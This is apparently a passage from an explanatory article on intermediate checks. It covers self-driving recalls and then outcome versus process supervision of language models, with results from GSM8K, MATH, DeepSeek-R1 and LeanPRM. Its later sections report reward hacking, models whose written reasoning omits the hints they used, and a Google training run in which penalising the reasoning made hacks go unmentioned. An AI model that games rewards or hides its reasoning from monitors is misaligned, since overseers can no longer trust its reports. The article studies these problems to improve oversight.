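| October 2024 | Tesla | Investigation of 2.4 million cars | Four crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian |
| May 2025 | Waymo | Recall of about 1,200 cars | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers |
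| October 2025 | Tesla | Investigation of 2.9 million cars | 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights |
| December 2025 | Waymo | Recall of about 3,000 cars | Driving past stopped school buses |

The numbers of cars mostly reflect each fleet's size, so they don't measure risk. A recall may also require only a software update.

The table doesn't clearly separate the two designs either. Tesla's 2023 recall and the November 2023 fatal crash in the 2024 investigation both came before its end-to-end software reached customers in early 2024. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a separate check can fail too. The company's validation layer is supposed to test paths against traffic law, but it evidently allowed some cars to pass buses whose signals required them to stop.

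### Why the records can't settle the argument

Waymo's and Tesla's cars differ in much more than how their networks are built:

| | Waymo's driverless service | Tesla's customer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps of the service area | Navigation maps |
| Where they drive | Areas that Waymo has prepared | A much wider range of roads |
| Human supervision | No driver in the car | A driver who must be ready to take over |

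Any of these could explain a difference in crashes. Waymo might do better in fog because it has radar, even if both companies used the same network. Thirumalai told Axios that removing sensors worsened perception in Waymo's own models, which suggests that sensors matter whatever the design.

Supervision can hide a large difference in software reliability. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99% of these mistakes, one per million miles goes uncorrected. A driverless car that makes one such mistake per million miles has the same record, although its software is 100 times more reliable. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because a supervising driver may become inattentive and fail to correct a mistake that an alert driver would have avoided.

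Serious crashes are also too rare for quick comparisons. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company must drive about 300 million miles without any deaths. The software changes during that time, so the record covers many versions of the system.

A fair comparison would, like the matched X-ray tests, keep everything the same except the one thing being tested, which here is the design. One company could train an end-to-end planner and a staged planner on the same data, give them the same sensors and maps, and run both through the same simulated and recorded scenes. To measure what a validation layer adds, it could run the same planner with and without the layer and count the crashes prevented, the safe paths rejected and any new crashes caused by unnecessary braking. Waymo has the simulator and the driving data to do this, and publishing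 the counts would let others test Thirumalai's claim that a pure end-to-end system falls short.

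## Language models: written reasoning as the intermediate step

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a tissue map, this intermediate step takes no special training to read, and a model can produce it for almost any subject. In training, developers can use outcome supervision, which rewards the model when its final answer is right regardless of its reasoning, or process supervision, which judges each step of the reasoning.

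The difference between outcome supervision and process supervision matters when bad reasoning leads to a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. If crossing out digits gave the right answer on every training problem, outcome supervision would reward it and the model would learn the shortcut. Process supervision would reject the step even in 16/64, where the answer is correct.

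### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued that developers should supervise process wherever they can. Their case has four premises:

1. For many important tasks, nobody can measure the outcome in time to learn from it.
2. Where people can measure an outcome, the measure only approximates what they want, and a capable enough system will raise the measure at the expense of the goal.
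3. People can divide long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, and can judge each of those.
4. The parts keep their meaning only if each one learns its own job, and not whatever improves the overall result.

The opening premise is hard to dispute, because developers can't wait 30 years for feedback on a model that forecasts a vaccine's effects over 30 years. This shows that outcome supervision is unavailable, but it doesn't show that process supervision would work. The premise about measures is partly a prediction about future systems, although developers already see milder versions of the problem.

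Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The system searches for studies, discards those that cover the wrong people, lack a randomised control group or have a high risk of bias, and summarises the rest. A person can check whether a study assigned its patients at random without knowing whether iron helps. For other tasks, the result is easier to check than the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of laying out a computer chip. The chip's power consumption is easy to measure, but judging the individual design decisions takes detailed expert knowledge.

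To support the last premise, Stuhlmüller and Byun cite MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks is nominally a model of how the game develops, but because the networks are trained together, it need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

They conceded that structured systems for vision and language had lost to end-to-end ones. They hoped a process-based system could stay process-based by reviewing every proposed change and rejecting any that blurred the role of a part, even if the change improved results. Ivan Vendrov objected that a system's maintainers would have little reason to include such a reviewer, because they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its outcome. He thought modular designs were more likely to win by costing less. For example, the maker of a robotic arm could combine a general vision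 network with a general movement network and share the cost of training them with many other users. Sharing the networks would preserve the interface between them, but only as far as reuse requires, which may not be enough for a person to check it.

### Two experiments with mathematics problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The other started from five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the procedure.

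The team also trained reward models, which estimate after each step whether a solution is sound. One was trained only on whether the final answers were right, and another was also trained on people's labels for 9,856 steps. In the test, each system generated 96 solutions per problem, and its final answer was either the most common one or one selected using a reward model's scores. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions that had reached the right answer.

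| Model learned from | Selection by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Judge trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Judge trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Judge trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

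The models in the top two rows give nearly the same share of wrong answers. But a test of final answers would miss every solution that has a right answer and a wrong step. In 1,000 problems, the model trained on final answers would produce about 150 of these solutions, compared with about 90 for the model that imitated people.

The figures in the last column are rough because raters often disagreed. The top two figures fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters report it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. The imitating model does better by either standard. Some errors were only slips of language. For example, one solution had the right arithmetic but the wording that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

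The judge trained only on final answers matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the kind of final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

A judge can also serve as a check after training. When the system in the bottom row declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest was 2.7%.

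In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison on MATH, a set of harder problems, using about 800,000 labels for individual solution steps. They generated many solutions to each problem and had a judge choose one. The judge trained on steps chose a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the judge trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. This makes sense because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing.

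The company called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. The comparison also tested the judges only on choosing between finished solutions, which is an easier test than training a model to earn high scores from them.

### Why developers went back to checking answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on answers when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two parts:

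reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, a rule compares the final answer with the known one. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between set markers. Neither check depends on whether the reasoning is correct.

DeepSeek tried judging individual reasoning steps but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. Outside tidy mathematics problems, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is right. A learned judge also encourages reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, and developers must keep retraining the judge to limit this.

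Reward hacking is a bigger problem in training than in Lightman and colleagues' test. A judge is itself a neural network and can rely on shortcuts. If it overrates confident wording, a model that only submits solutions will sometimes benefit by chance, but training it on the judge's scores will make its wording steadily more confident. Comparing a number with the known answer leaves much less room for reward hacking.

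DeepSeek's choice fits Vendrov's prediction, although both the appeal of training on outcomes and the weakness of methods for judging individual steps influenced it. Labeling steps can make some tasks learnable from far fewer examples, but in practice this depends on the labels being correct.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also argues that learned step judges can be gamed, and proposes using a program to check each step against a declared specification. Like the geometric checks on tissue maps, the program can miss plausible errors, such as a wrong date.

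### Judging steps in 2026

Mathematical proofs have revived interest in step judges, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. However, judges trained on easier material are poorly suited to proofs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step judges usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

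*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaced human labels with labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A language model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary words and once in Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. The team labeled the steps before the first failure as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced labels for 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs. The team then trained small judge models that read only the ordinary words.

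A judge can learn a shortcut here too, such as labelling every step correct. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied two shares to score the step labels on any proof with an error:

step score = share of correct steps recognised × share of incorrect steps recognised

If a proof contains both kinds of step, giving them all the same label scores zero.

The table compares larger commercial models with small judges, all based on the same model with 4 billion weights. The middle column shows how often a judge labelled every step of a proof correctly. The last column shows accuracy on human-graded olympiad proofs, averaged over correct and incorrect ones, so guessing gives 50%.

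| Judge | All steps labelled correctly | Accuracy on olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no extra training | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Small model, human labels | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Small model, Lean labels | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 85.4% |

The olympiad results are better evidence for the Lean labels, because the other test came from the same process as the training data. The small judge improved only slightly in practice. When it chose between 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice. The judge trained on human labels accepted about 79% of all the olympiad proofs, although only 30% were correct. It kept a lead of 8.1 points on a benchmark of shorter solutions like those it had trained on.

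Four commercial models (the three in the table and Claude Sonnet 5) all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in the step-labelling test. If their errors were independent, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would be less than one. The test's own labels may be wrong for some of those 26, but agreement between several models is still weak evidence that a proof is right.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

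A judge can find every written step correct even if the model reached its answer another way. A language model can use its written reasoning to produce an answer, but it can also work directly from the question, just as the end-to-end robot could still use its raw camera images. Uesato and colleagues warned that most of the reasoning may take place in the network's internal activity, and that the written steps need not represent it.

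Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. In one version, the answer appeared in data attached to the question. For cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

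The hint acts as a shortcut because it gives away the answer in the test but would be missing in real use. In most cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer and no mention of the hint. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Training a model to write more informative explanations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ananthula and Kumarappan, who trained models to include a verifier's verdict in their explanations, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. The explanations could convey the verdict without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

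How much this matters depends on what the written steps can establish. In mathematics, a complete and correct argument proves its conclusion, even if the model guessed the conclusion first. But if a model recommends rejecting a job applicant for lack of experience, a reader can confirm that the applicant lacks experience and still not know whether the recommendation depended on the applicant's gender. To find out, someone would have to change the gender in the application and run the model again.

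### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Models do mention some of their faults in their reasoning, so reading it can still reveal problems. An accident at Google shows how training can reduce this benefit. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking fell by mistake on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

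| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose that the signs in the solutions track the true number of hacks, and that there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent. By the end there would be 126, about 46 of them silent. Anyone who monitored only the wording would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although the number of hacks had grown by a quarter.

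The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, though two runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

The penalty targeted a sign of the fault, so training could reduce the penalty by removing either the fault or the sign. Here the sign declined while the fault increased. Process supervision in mathematics has a better record because developers want to improve the steps themselves. When Uesato and colleagues trained models on their judges' scores, human raters, whose assessments were separate from those scores, found few wrong steps in the models' output.

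A check is therefore most informative when developers keep it out of training, as they do with held-out test examples. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise recommends putting as little pressure on the reasoning as possible. The speaker's team rewarded only outcomes during reinforcement learning, but acknowledged that an earlier stage of training had put some pressure on the reasoning. Rewarding good steps can make the reasoning more accurate but also less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing.

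### Proofs that a machine can check

This conflict matters much less when a machine can verify the complete result. In Lean, a person or model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. An accepted proof is therefore valid whether it was found by insight, by trying thousands of variations, or by a shortcut such as copying the pattern of a similar problem.

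One attempt in the LeanPRM collection shows how this works. Its first four steps pass. The fifth asserts, without giving a reason, that conjugation by y leaves x unchanged, which means that

y · x · y⁻¹ = x.

This holds only if x and y give the same product in either order. The attempt hadn't established that, so the step failed.

Lean's acceptance is much more informative than its rejection, because Lean can reject a sound idea that is badly written in the formal language. To measure this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 99 proofs without showing it the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The team then discarded the kinds of failure that most often came from the formal version. Even in the two largest categories they kept, the reviewer considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound.

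Checking a proof also doesn't show whether it proves what people wanted to know. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams as one of several recent AI solutions to long-standing open problems. The paper is on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, a simple method takes about n² steps. The paper gives a "truly subquadratic" algorithm, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power below 2. Anyone who wants to use the result needs to know that the proof is valid, but not how the researchers or their software found it.

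A formal version of the theorem would have to define what counts as a step. If multiplying numbers of any length counted as one step, a program could do an enormous amount of work in a few steps. Lean could then accept a valid proof that the program runs faster than it could on any real computer. Someone who knows the subject must therefore read the formal statement and its definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

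Lean can't make this comparison, because the intended meaning exists only in people's minds or in ordinary language. For the LeanPRM collection, a language model discarded badly posed statements and checked whether the written steps matched the formal ones. These checks depend on the same fallible judgement as grading written reasoning.
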